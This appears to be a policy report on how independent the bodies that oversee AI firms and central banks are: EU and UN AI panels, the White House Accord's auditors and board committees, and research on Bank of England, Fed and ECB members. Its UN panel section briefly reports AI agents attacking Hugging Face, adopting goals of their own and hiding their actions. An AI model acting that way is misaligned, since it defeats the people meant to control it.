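OpenAI and Anthropic largely designed the bodies that oversee them. In three other cases, governments helped set the rules. The European Union has appointed 60 experts who can formally warn its AI regulator about a dangerous model, and the United Nations has appointed 40 to report on what scientists know about AI. In the United States, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord in which each company promises to work with an outside auditor and to put an independent committee of directors in charge of its safety controls.

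### How the European Commission chose its experts

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office. The scientific panel advises the AI Office, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules.

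The Commission picks up to 60 members after a public call for applications. It must appoint between one and three nationals of each EU country and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, as long as suitable people apply and the panel still covers the subjects it needs. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these 30 countries.

Zenner (2025), an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, traced the quotas to the member states in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*. The Commission needed their approval for the regulation. He doubted that every small country had an expert on the most advanced models, and wanted the Commission to look instead for people who had tested such models from outside the companies that made them.

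The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the 60 appointments on 1 June. Based on the nationalities on the Commission's list, 49 members come from the EU, Iceland or Norway. The other 11, including the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, take up all but one of the 12 places open to the rest of the world. Every EU country has at least one member. The quotas clearly shaped the panel, but outsiders don't know who was turned away, so they can't tell how much expertise the panel lost as a result.

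Whatever their cost, the quotas served national governments. They gave AI companies no say in who joined.

### Ties to companies and to the Commission

Members of the EU panel may not work for any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models during their term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any other interest that might reasonably seem to compromise their independence, including the interests of close relatives, and update the declaration when something changes. The Commission publishes these declarations.

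OpenAI's safety committee has no published independence rule as strict as the EU's. Adam D'Angelo, a committee member, would probably not qualify under the EU rule because his company runs a chatbot service.

But the EU's restriction applies only during the term. The regulation sets no cooling-off period, so an expert can leave an AI company just before joining the panel or take a job at one just after leaving it. It also doesn't expressly forbid members from owning shares in AI companies, though they would have to declare them.

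The regulation does much less to separate members from the Commission. The AI Office helps run the panel's secretariat, and the panel needs the secretariat's agreement on its rules of procedure. The Commission also appoints the chair, on the panel's recommendation, and chooses which members work on each task. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reported that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor on the panel, had become Lead Scientific Adviser, apparently to the AI Office.

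This closeness matters when the panel and the Commission disagree, for instance if members want to act against a company and officials would prefer to wait. It does not necessarily help the companies, since the panel advises the Commission about them.

### Sixty terms that end together

Members of the EU panel serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew any number of times, though the chair and vice-chair can serve only two terms in those roles. When a member leaves early, the replacement serves only the rest of that member's term. All 60 terms therefore end together, around June 2028, and the Commission could then replace the whole panel at once.

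Until then members are fairly well protected against dismissal. The regulation allows the Commission to end a member's term if she resigns, loses her independence or breaks confidentiality, but not for disagreeing with officials. The expected loss from dissenting, pR, comes from the renewal decision.

The monetary part of R is probably small. Members earn a fee only when the Commission appoints them to lead or contribute to a task that the AI Office has requested, so they appear to be unpaid for warnings they prepare on their own initiative. But a seat also brings standing and early knowledge of enforcement, and a member who hopes to keep these benefits has a reason to avoid annoying the Commission and much less reason to worry about annoying OpenAI or Google.

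### How the panel can raise an alarm

The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or when a model seems to meet the law's conditions for systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets these conditions if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

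An alert goes through these steps:

1. Members prepare a reasoned case, on their own initiative if they wish.
2. A simple majority of the panel, 31 of the 60 members, votes to send it.
3. The AI Office has two weeks to decide what to do, counted from when it has all the information it wants.
4. The office either closes the alert or starts to act. It can demand documents from the company, evaluate the model or request measures to reduce the risk.

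An alert can also lead the Commission to classify a model as a systemic risk, which places further duties on its provider, such as reporting serious incidents.

An alert needs the support of a majority of all 60 members, not only of those who vote. If 40 took part, more than three-quarters of them would have to support it. The panel can make a majority easier to reach by adopting a silence procedure, under which members who don't object by a deadline count as agreeing.

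Members may also find it hard to gather evidence. To get documents from a company, the member leading a task needs the backing of a third of the panel and must show that the task can't be done without those documents. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it refuses, it must give the panel reasons, but the regulation doesn't require it to give reasons for closing an alert.

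By the earlier formula, 60 members whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to only about 3.2 independent ones. The better argument for such a large panel is that it can cover more subjects, from cyber attacks to measuring computing power.

The University of Cambridge says that five of the members, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, belong or used to belong to one of its research centres. Even if those five always agreed, they would make up only 10 of the 1,770 pairs of members, so they would barely raise the average correlation between members. The centre's outlook is more likely to spread through the chair's influence over the agenda.

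### No known alert

There is no public record of the EU panel sending an alert. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which companies lost control of models, and about whether people can still monitor what models do. The Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, describes the meeting but mentions no alert.

As far as is publicly known, the AI Office has acted without one. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some requests, sent to companies the Commission didn't name, concerned safety, security and independent testing. Mondaq's account doesn't connect these to the panel.

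The absence of a public alert so far is weak evidence about whether the panel's members are willing to confront a company. The panel is only months old, and it may have sent an alert privately. The regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for confidential business information, but doesn't expressly require it to publish alerts.

### The UN panel reports on science

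Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. It publishes a yearly report, which may inform policy but not prescribe it, and shorter briefs on particular subjects. It can't warn a regulator or delay a release, and it has no right to demand a company's documents.

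The UN panel has 40 members, who serve in their personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General holds an open call with published criteria and recommends a list of candidates. He must balance regions, sexes and levels of technological development, and give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by governments. The General Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, then appoints the people on the list. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff can't serve. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

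The UN relies on disclosure to manage conflicts of interest. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so after their appointment. The resolution does not exclude people with ties to AI companies, and Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, says some members come from the private sector. However, the limit of two members per employer prevents any company from holding more than 5% of the seats.

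The UN provides staff for the panel from its existing resources, and the resolution encourages governments, foundations and private businesses to make voluntary contributions, which the UN must publish. An AI company could therefore help pay for the panel's work, but its donation would not give it a vote on the panel's membership.

The resolution has no rule on second terms or removing members. All terms end on 11 February 2029, so the General Assembly could face the same complete turnover as the European Commission. The Assembly may also reconsider the whole panel sooner, during a review of the UN's digital policy at the session that opens in September 2027. A member who worries about whether the panel will survive that review has some reason to avoid offending governments, whatever happens to her own seat.

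### Disputes over the first UN members

The General Assembly had created the panel without a vote, but appointing its members was more contentious. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the United States asked for a vote on 12 February 2026, and the list of members passed by 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against it.

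The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, she also objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members.

The second complaint has some force. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The search was wide, and the UN had to publish its criteria in advance. But the resolution didn't require it to explain why it chose one qualified candidate over another, which matters when about 98% of candidates are turned down.

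Ukraine abstained because of one nominee. Its representative said that the expert Russia put forward had close links to Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so a country could not withhold support from one nominee without withholding it from the other 39.

Ukraine's complaint also shows a weakness of relying on disclosure. If the expert had declared his position at the bank, he would have met the UN's formal requirement, but it would still have been up to the Secretary-General to decide whether the conflict was serious enough to drop him.

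Britain supported the appointments but urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for weighing evidence and handling disagreements. Without published procedures, readers can't easily tell whether cautious wording in a report reflects scientific doubt or a compromise between members.

The panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September, examined the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The brief concluded that the incident gave no assurance that people could reliably keep AI agents under control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The brief also raised the concern that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they are doing. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU's, said that the incident raised "serious questions about the way AI agents are currently trained".

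This blunt criticism of a practice common to the leading companies shows that the panel's members don't feel obliged to flatter them. But OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra more than two weeks earlier, and the panel had no role in that decision.

### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended but didn't sign.

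Under the AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders, the companies committed to four layers of control. Two are internal: safeguards that monitor models during training and use, and a team that checks whether the safeguards work. The other two involve people who are supposed to be independent. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's wording.

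In the third layer, each company works with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". In the fourth, it designates "an independent committee of the board of directors" to receive reports from the internal team and the auditors and make sure the problems they find are fixed.

The published wording of these commitments sets no term for the auditor or the committee's members. It doesn't define "independent" or require a company to change auditors after a set number of years, as many countries do for audits of company accounts. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

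Because of these gaps, a company could hire a firm that depends on it for most of its income, and drop that firm after a critical report. It could also choose a narrow assessment, since an auditor can check whether controls work as intended without having to assess whether they are sufficient.

The Accord also has no test for whether a board committee is independent enough. OpenAI could perhaps name its Safety and Security Committee, which has five members, three of whom also sit on the board of the company they oversee. Anthropic could name its safety and risk committee, whose two members hold seats that the Long-Term Benefit Trust controls.

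In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little harsh, since a company that hires a serious auditor would gain a check that many AI companies now lack. The signatories also accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later. But for now, each company decides how serious an auditor to hire.

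### What has followed the Accord

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says the force is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee on AI safety, but he didn't name any members or explain what it would do.

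When the companies met officials on 3 December, they agreed that each would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report. Each would also "aim to" have its independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review the company's compliance with the Accord. The companies promised minimum standards for internal controls by that date too.

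The dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing. The companies choose and hire the auditor. The report mentions no limit on how long an auditor may serve, no test of independence and no penalty for missing a deadline.

### Can a company influence who reviews it?

| | EU panel | UN panel | Accord's auditor | Accord's board committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewers | European Commission | Secretary-General recommends, General Assembly appoints | The company | The company |
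| Length of service | Two years, renewable without limit | Three years, no rule on renewal | No rule | No rule |
| Ties to AI companies | No job or conflicting contract during the term; other interests declared | Declared | "Independent", undefined | "Independent", undefined |
| What can follow from a bad finding | Legal demands and measures, if the AI Office agrees | Public criticism | A report to the board committee | Repairs, if the company carries them out |

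AI companies have no formal role in choosing the EU's experts, but they can offer them jobs after their terms and know far more about their own models than the experts do. Unlike Axon's and Google's advisers, however, the EU's experts don't have to rely on what a company chooses to tell them, because the Commission can legally demand information and fine companies for misleading answers.

At the UN, the companies have less influence over who is chosen, although their employees can apply and their money can support the work. Governments have most of the influence. They can nominate candidates, they vote on the list, and they will decide whether the panel continues. Companies also have less reason to interfere, since the panel assesses research across the whole field and no single company stands to lose a product launch because of who sits on it.

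Under the Accord, the company hires its auditor and designates the committee that reads the auditor's reports. At Anthropic, the trustees' role in electing directors limits this control somewhat, but that protection comes from the company's own charter, not from anything Trump and the six companies signed.

When officials choose panel members instead of companies, the officials have preferences too. The first sign of the Commission's preferences will come in 2028, when it decides which of its 60 experts to keep. Outsiders will be able to compare the old and new lists of members, but they may not be able to tell whether the experts who lost their seats were the ones who had pressed for an alert, because the regulation doesn't require the panel to publish how each member voted.

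## The Bank of England's outside rate-setters

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates, and the Bank publishes how each member votes. Five of the nine members work for the Bank. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, appoints the other four from outside the Bank for short, renewable terms.

The committee first met in June 1997 and aims to keep inflation at 2%. Higher interest rates usually slow price rises but also reduce output and jobs. Economists call members who lean towards higher rates hawks and those who lean towards lower rates doves. Researchers can use the published votes to check whether outsiders vote differently from Bank executives and whether members' voting changes the longer they serve.

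### Three years, renewable once

The original *Bank of England Act 1998* gave appointed members three-year terms, but allowed some of the first terms to be shorter so that they would end at different times. Anyone replacing a member who left early served only the rest of that member's term. Parliament later changed several of these rules. The table shows the rules for outside members as of April 2013, according to *Schedule 3 Monetary Policy Committee* (1998).

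| Subject | Rule for outside members |
|---|---|
| Length of term | Three years |
| Renewal | No more than two appointments in total |
| Extension | The Chancellor may add up to six months to each term, but time added to the first comes off the second |
| Barred from membership | Ministers, paid civil servants, directors of the Bank and some members of its Financial Policy Committee |
| Grounds for dismissal | Three months' absence without permission, bankruptcy, or being "unable or unfit" to do the job |
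| Who can dismiss | The Bank's Oversight Committee, with the Chancellor's consent |

Parliament added the limit of two appointments in 2009. With both extensions, an outside member can serve at most six and a half years. Parliament also dropped the rule that a replacement serves only the rest of the predecessor's term. A replacement now gets a full three years, so the spacing of terms depends partly on when members leave.

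An outside member has good protection during her term. Neither the Chancellor nor the Bank can act alone to dismiss her for voting against the Chancellor's wishes. She can be dismissed as "unfit", which is a vague term, but both would have to agree that it applied. The Chancellor has more influence at the end of a term, when he decides whether to reappoint or extend her. He can also learn her views easily, because the votes are public and a Treasury representative may attend the meetings and speak.

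Most outside members are part-time, so their other work could create conflicts of interest. The list of people barred from membership covers government and Bank posts but not private jobs. The Bank must instead maintain a code on conflicts, which it approves after consulting the Treasury. According to the Bank of England's *Conflicts of interest and the Monetary Policy Committee*, this code applies to the Chancellor's appointees as well as the Bank's own staff.

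### The same evidence and the same meeting

Few committees allow as close a comparison of insiders and outsiders as the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee. *Preferences or private assessments on a monetary policy committee* (Hansen, McMahon and Velasco Rivera, 2014) explains that every member receives all the staff briefings on monetary policy and attends the whole meeting. Members then vote on the same question, with one vote each. The governor proposes a rate he expects most members to support, and anyone who disagrees states the rate they prefer.

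At least one member of the Monetary Policy Committee dissented at 64% of its 142 regular meetings between June 1997 and March 2009, when its main decision became how many assets to buy. The committee met monthly at the time, and an amendment published by Better Regulation later reduced this to eight meetings a year.

The insiders do have some advantages. They work at the Bank full-time and manage the staff who prepare the briefings. David Blanchflower, an outside member from 2006, later complained that the governor, Mervyn King, controlled the hiring and firing of the forecasting team, which "did his bidding". Five insiders who agree can also outvote all four outsiders. Members explain their views in turn before the vote, so some can hear their colleagues before they commit.

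If outside members vote differently from internal ones, that doesn't prove that being an outsider is the reason. The Bank has said it wants outside members for expertise it doesn't already have, so the Chancellor may choose people who would have voted differently even if they had held internal posts.

### Do outsiders vote differently?

*Outsiders at the Bank of England's MPC* (Gerlach-Kristen, 2009) found that outsiders dissent more often than insiders and tend to prefer lower interest rates, especially in downturns. It also found that outsiders' dissents, unlike insiders', helped to forecast later rate changes, so outsiders weren't just being difficult. But a dissent that predicts the committee's next move may still be wrong, since the committee may go on to make a mistake.

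Kristin Forbes, an outside member who left in 2017, said in a speech reported by the New Statesman that about 10% of votes in the committee's first 16 years went against the majority, and that insiders cast a third of those dissenting votes. If all nine seats were filled throughout, insiders dissented in about 6% of their votes and outsiders in about 15%.

By contrast, Besley, Meads and Surico (2007), in *Insiders versus Outsiders in Monetary Policy-Making*, found that members differed from each other, but that insiders and outsiders did not differ significantly in how they reacted to the Bank's forecasts of inflation and output. They used 971 votes by 19 members at 122 meetings between 1997 and July 2007, leaving out anyone with less than two years' experience. For each member, they estimated how the preferred interest rate depended on the forecasts and on the member's own previous vote.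 Besley was an outside member at the time.

With only nineteen people, a moderate difference could easily go undetected, so this is not strong evidence that the groups behave alike. *The Policy Choices and Reaction Functions of Bank of England MPC Members* reports that outsiders do react differently to the forecasts. It also reports that insiders are more likely to vote as a bloc and to be on the winning side, and argues that the committee's design favours them.

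*Decade of dissent*, which covers the first ten years, found that members' career experience had a negligible effect on dissent, while forecast inflation had a pronounced effect. It calls the division between insiders and outsiders "overly simplistic" because individual members also differ in ways that their status doesn't explain. The evidence still favours Gerlach-Kristen's finding that outsiders dissent more on average, but a member's status is a poor predictor of her vote at a particular meeting.

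### Different aims or different information?

An outsider who votes for a lower rate may care more about jobs, or she may assess the economy differently. Hansen and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by combining votes from the 142 meetings with a survey of City economists and the prices of financial contracts, which showed what people expected before each meeting.

The researchers used voting patterns to distinguish hawks from members with better information. A hawk votes for the higher rate more often whatever the state of the economy, while a better-informed member votes for it more often when the economy needs it and less often when it doesn't. The researchers couldn't directly observe which rate was needed, so they inferred it from the votes and the expectations together.

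They found that the two groups differed in both respects. Assuming each member voted for the rate she thought best, insiders voted for the higher rate once they saw about a 35% chance that it was right, while outsiders needed about 66%. Insiders' private readings of the economy were also more precise, with an estimated error of 0.39 against 0.54 for outsiders.

The estimated difference between the two groups' aims depends heavily on what is assumed about how members vote. It almost disappears if members are assumed to vote strategically, with each considering what her colleagues must have seen for her own vote to be decisive. The simpler assumption, that members do not vote strategically, predicted votes slightly better.

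The finding that insiders know more is also less certain than it looks. *What Do Outside Experts Bring To A Committee* (Hansen and McMahon, 2010) used votes from the same period and concluded that outsiders had more precise private information. It compared votes with market expectations, so a member who often departed from those expectations appeared to know something the market didn't. The 2014 method judged members partly against a correct answer inferred from everyone's votes. If insiders vote as a bloc, some of their agreement may be counted as accuracy.

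Hansen and colleagues then used their estimates to simulate other committees. When the economy was most uncertain, five insiders together were 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to choose correctly than one alone. Adding four more insiders raised this by only 1 to 3 points. Replacing insiders with outsiders did not improve accuracy overall, and the researchers concluded that a fairly small committee of well-informed insiders would do well.

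This is a reasonable argument against appointing outsiders solely to improve the average forecast, but accuracy isn't the only reason to appoint them. Outsiders might also make staff defend their assumptions or lead the public to trust the decision more. The simulation measures neither effect, and Hansen and colleagues accept that outsiders may bring other kinds of value.

### Voting tough to earn a reputation

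*Delayed Doves: MPC Voting Behaviour of Externals* reported that new outside members voted much like insiders but began to prefer lower rates after about a year. Hansen and McMahon (2016), in *First Impressions Matter*, offer an explanation in which members' aims never change, so the shift need not mean that somebody had won them over.

In their model, each member knows how much weight she gives to output compared with inflation, but the public doesn't. The public can only watch how she votes. The model then works as follows:

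1. The member combines the shared evidence with her own reading and estimates the chance that the economy needs the higher rate.
2. She votes for that rate if the odds are greater than her personal cut-off, C. A member with C = 1 needs a chance above 50%, and a dove has a higher cut-off.
3. If a new member votes for the lower rate, the public suspects that she is a dove and expects more inflation in future.
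4. Those expectations make her later work harder, because in the model output rises only when inflation is higher than people expected. She therefore has an extra reason to vote for the higher rate while she is new.
5. Near the end of her service, she has little future left in which to benefit from a tough reputation. Her cut-off rises to the level that reflects her real aims.

For an experienced member, the cut-off is

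C = (L₀ + θk₀) / (L₁ − θk₁)

The subscript 0 refers to an economy that needs the lower rate and 1 to one that needs the higher rate. L is the cost of missing the inflation target by choosing wrongly, k is the extra inflation that a lower rate brings, and θ is the weight the member gives to output. For a new member, the cut-off is

C = (L₀ + θ(k₀ − δΔ₀)) / (L₁ − θ(k₁ − δΔ₁))

Here Δ is the rise in expected future inflation if she votes for the lower rate, and δ is how much she values the future relative to the present. Since Δ is positive, the fraction has a smaller numerator and a larger denominator than it does for an experienced member, so her cut-off starts lower. If θ is zero, she cares only about inflation and her cut-off never changes.

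Suppose that both values of L are 1, both values of k are 0.5 and δΔ is 0.3. A member with θ = 1 has a cut-off of 1.5 when new and 3 when experienced, so the chance she requires before voting for the higher rate rises from 60% to 75%. With θ = 0.2, it rises only from 52% to 55%. The model therefore predicts that every member who cares at all about output will become less willing to vote for the higher rate with experience, and that doves will change most.

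### What happened to the votes

Hansen and McMahon tested both predictions on 1,246 votes by 27 members between June 1997 and March 2009. They counted members as new for their first 18 meetings. Experienced members were 9.2 percentage points less likely than new ones to vote for the higher rate, after allowing for each member's usual leaning and for conditions at each meeting.

Members might also have changed how they voted because they became better at reading the economy, so the researchers estimated members' cut-offs and the precision of their information separately. The next table converts the average cut-offs into the chance a member would need to see before voting for the higher rate.

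| Group | Chance required when new | Chance required when experienced |
|---|---|---|
| All members | 47% | 76% |
| Insiders | 15% | 44% |
| Outsiders | 59% | 88% |

Members' information did not become more precise with experience. Their cut-offs rose, and rose more among those who generally favoured lower rates, as the model predicts. The result held when the researchers excluded the committee's first 18 meetings, and when they excluded King, who had attended every meeting.

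They also simulated how early toughness affected interest rates. Over five years, or 60 meetings, a committee whose new members voted to earn a reputation made about 4.0 wrong decisions, compared with 6.3 for one whose members always followed their real aims. The pressure to look tough made dovish outsiders more neutral, which outweighed the harm of making insiders too hawkish. The authors therefore favour regular turnover and suggest it might be best to reappoint insiders and replace outsiders.

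This argument for turnover holds only if outsiders can see the votes. Publishing votes reveals much less than publishing full transcripts, which the US Federal Reserve does.

### Why a change over time need not be capture

If the signalling model is right, a member's later votes are closer to her real judgement than her early ones. Using her first year as the standard of independence would therefore make her later votes look less independent when they are more so.

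In Hansen and McMahon's estimates, the gap between outsiders and executives grew, and experienced members were 16 percentage points more likely to dissent than new ones. This is also hard to reconcile with capture by the Bank. If executives had gradually won over the outsiders, the gap should have narrowed and the outsiders should have dissented less.

*First impressions matter* (Hansen and McMahon, 2011), an earlier version of the research, found no evidence of capture by industry, although businesses that want cheap loans might also try to influence members. In the later version, members' cut-offs rose whatever their past or future careers, so the rise doesn't seem to come from one group seeking a particular kind of job.

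Learning is another innocent explanation, but it fits less well because people who study the same growing body of evidence should usually agree more over time, and these members' views moved apart.

Early conformity is harder to rule out. A new outsider may follow the insiders until she feels confident enough to disagree, which would also produce more dissent later. Hansen and McMahon reply that insiders' cut-offs rose too, so there was no fixed Bank view for outsiders to gradually move away from. But their 2010 estimates showed outsiders becoming more dovish after a year while insiders hardly changed, which fits conformity well. Some of the change may therefore come from growing confidence, even if reputation explains the rest.

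King denied that the committee signalled with its votes, saying in a remark quoted in VoxEU's *How central banks set interest rates* that the pattern of votes reflected views of the data, "not a hint about where rates will go". His denial doesn't directly contradict the model, in which each new member protects her own reputation and nobody coordinates a message about the next decision.

### Does the hope of another term matter?

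Willem Buiter, one of the first outside members, argued in an open letter to the Chancellor, Gordon Brown, in January 2000 that outsiders should serve a single three-year term to protect "both the appearance and the substance of independence". Brown then reappointed none of the original four.

Renewal remained uncommon for the next decade. Of the 14 outsiders who served between 1997 and March 2009, only Stephen Nickell, Kate Barker and Andrew Sentance had received another term by October 2010. Barker had received two further terms, which the limit added in 2009 would now prevent. Some of the others left before completing a full term, so the Chancellor did not necessarily refuse to reappoint them.

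The ten outside members who had left by March 2009 served an average of 36 months, the length of one standard term. At that rate, about a third of the outside seats would get a new member each year. This estimate somewhat overstates turnover because it leaves out members who were still serving, including Barker.

In a 2010 paper, Hansen and McMahon used Buiter's letter to test whether the hope of renewal affected votes. They treated outsiders as having little hope of another term from February 2000, just after the letter, until February 2003, when Brown's decision to reappoint Nickell became known. They compared votes from those three years with the other votes up to 2009.

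When renewal seemed likely, new outsiders voted as though they had much more private information. The estimated error in that information was 0.88, compared with 2.70 when renewal seemed unlikely. Insiders showed no similar change. The authors suggest that new outsiders exaggerated their expertise by voting against conventional opinion, hoping the Chancellor would want to keep an expert.

If the Chancellor values independent thinkers, dissent could make reappointment more likely, in which case p is negative and the expected loss from dissenting, pR, becomes a gain. A member who wants another term would then have a reason to dissent even when she privately agrees with the majority. Her dissents would be less informative, although she would look more independent. This is almost the reverse of the usual worry about renewal, which assumes that dissent makes reappointment less likely.

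The evidence for this is fairly weak. The difference between the two periods was significant only at the 10% level, and only five outsiders were in their first year at any time between February 2000 and February 2003. The result also relies on the measure of private information that ranked insiders and outsiders in the opposite order from the 2014 study.

The same data contain weak evidence of the more familiar effect, in which the prospect of reappointment influences how members vote. Experienced outsiders were less dovish when they could hope for another term, perhaps because they wanted to avoid looking extreme. Outsiders who dissented in favour of higher rates were also more likely to be reappointed.

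Members who adjust their votes to win renewal should do so most as the decision approaches. In their 2016 paper, Hansen and McMahon found no significant change in members' votes during the last nine months of a term. They also found that hawkish insiders were, if anything, more likely to be reappointed, so a wish for another term can't easily explain why members became more dovish. These findings make it unlikely that the wish for renewal explains most of the change over tenure, but they don't rule out that some member softened a vote to keep her seat.

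### Dissent and groupthink

By 2017 Forbes was worried that dissent was disappearing from the committee. She devoted part of her final speech, "Failure to Launch", to the trend. Sentance later blamed the committee's failure to control inflation partly on groupthink, and said that dissenters had "either not been appointed to the MPC or suppressed when they were there".

Sentance knew the committee from the inside, but he had a stake in the dispute because he had often argued for higher rates as a member. His complaint about appointments is hard to test with voting records, because people the Chancellor never appointed cast no votes.

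Dissent later returned. When Maddock-Jones wrote about the committee in *Deep Dive*, its main rate was 5.25% and members had not agreed unanimously on rates since September 2021. Fund managers she interviewed saw the disagreement as a strength, and according to the article's headline, it proved the Bank had avoided groupthink.

The votes show only that members were willing to disagree in public about the next decision, which counts against the strong pressure to conform that Janis described. But members can disagree about a quarter of a percentage point while all relying on the same mistaken forecast. Besley and colleagues found that the Bank's inflation forecasts generally predicted how every member voted, so an error in those forecasts could mislead insiders and outsiders alike.

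## The Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank

An outside member of Britain's rate-setting committee normally needs the Chancellor's approval to stay beyond three years. Members of the Federal Reserve Board can serve for 14 years, and members of the European Central Bank's Executive Board serve a single eight-year term. Both terms are long so that members will outlast the politicians who appointed them and have less reason to please them.

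All these members work full-time for their banks, so their record is evidence about independence from whoever appoints a member, not about whether an outsider can stay independent of an organisation she reviews.

### Long terms on paper

The Federal Reserve Board has seven members, called governors. One 14-year term ends on 31 January of every even-numbered year. If every governor serves a full term, a president fills only two seats in four years and does not appoint a majority of four until the eighth year in office. The governors also hold seven of the twelve votes on the committee that sets American interest rates. The other five belong to heads of the regional Reserve Banks, whose appointments the governors must approve.

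The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro. Its Executive Board has six members, who share that decision with the heads of the national central banks.

| | Federal Reserve Board | ECB Executive Board |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints members | The president, with the Senate's consent | The EU's national leaders, by a weighted majority |
| Length of term | 14 years | 8 years |
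| Second term | Only for a governor who first finished somebody else's term | Never |
| When a member leaves early | The successor serves the rest of the term | The successor gets a new eight-year term |
| Who can remove a member | The president, for cause | The EU's Court of Justice, if the bank's own governing bodies ask it to |

The Fed's rule on successors keeps the terms evenly staggered, but some governors have to think about reappointment as a result. Lisa Cook joined the board in 2022 to finish the last two years of Janet Yellen's term, according to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026). She needed a new nomination from President Biden and another Senate vote to get a full term ending in 2038. The ECB avoids this problem by giving every new member eight years, but its terms drift out of their original spacing.

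The president also chooses the Fed's chair for a renewable four-year term, which gives ambitious governors another reason to please him. In July 2025, when President Trump was demanding lower interest rates, governors Christopher Waller and Michelle Bowman dissented in favour of a cut. Waller was widely considered a candidate for chair, so his vote could have come from ambition. It could also have come from good judgement, as he had already argued publicly that the job market was weakening, and official figures published two days after the vote revised recent job growth sharply down.

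### How long governors actually stay

Few governors serve close to 14 years. The table covers everyone who joined the board between 2001 and 2014, long enough ago that nearly all of them have left.

| Governor | Joined | Left | Years served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susan Bies | December 2001 | March 2007 | 5.3 |
| Mark Olson | December 2001 | June 2006 | 4.6 |
| Ben Bernanke | August 2002 | January 2014, after a gap in 2005–06 | 10.9 |
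| Donald Kohn | August 2002 | September 2010 | 8.1 |
| Kevin Warsh | February 2006 | March 2011 | 5.1 |
| Randall Kroszner | March 2006 | January 2009 | 2.9 |
| Frederic Mishkin | September 2006 | August 2008 | 2.0 |
| Elizabeth Duke | August 2008 | August 2013 | 5.1 |
| Daniel Tarullo | January 2009 | April 2017 | 8.2 |
| Janet Yellen | October 2010 | February 2018 | 7.3 |
| Sarah Bloom Raskin | October 2010 | March 2014 | 3.4 |
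| Jerome Powell | May 2012 | Still serving at the end of 2025 | 13.6 |
| Jeremy Stein | May 2012 | May 2014 | 2.0 |
| Stanley Fischer | May 2014 | October 2017 | 3.4 |
| Lael Brainard | June 2014 | February 2023 | 8.7 |

The average is about 6.0 years, or 5.5 without Powell. The table leaves out Yellen's earlier service in the 1990s and Warsh's return as chairman in 2026. Bernanke, now an Anthropic trustee, and Yellen both left the board when they stopped being chair, although each had about six years left in a governor's term.

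When members serve six years on average, more than one of the seven seats opens each year, rather than the one every two years set by the legal timetable. A president can then fill four seats in about three and a half years. For the last four presidents, the first chance to do this came much closer to that estimate than to the legal timetable.

| President | When four of the seven seats held governors he had first appointed | Time since he took office | Terms that had expired on schedule by then |
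|---|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | August 2002 | 1 year 6 months | 1 |
| Barack Obama | May 2012 | 3 years 4 months | 2 |
| Donald Trump, first term | December 2020 | 3 years 10 months | 2 |
| Joe Biden | September 2023 | 2 years 7 months | 1 |

All four presidents appointed a majority of the Board within a single four-year term, which the staggered schedule was supposed to prevent, and none of them had to dismiss anyone to do it.

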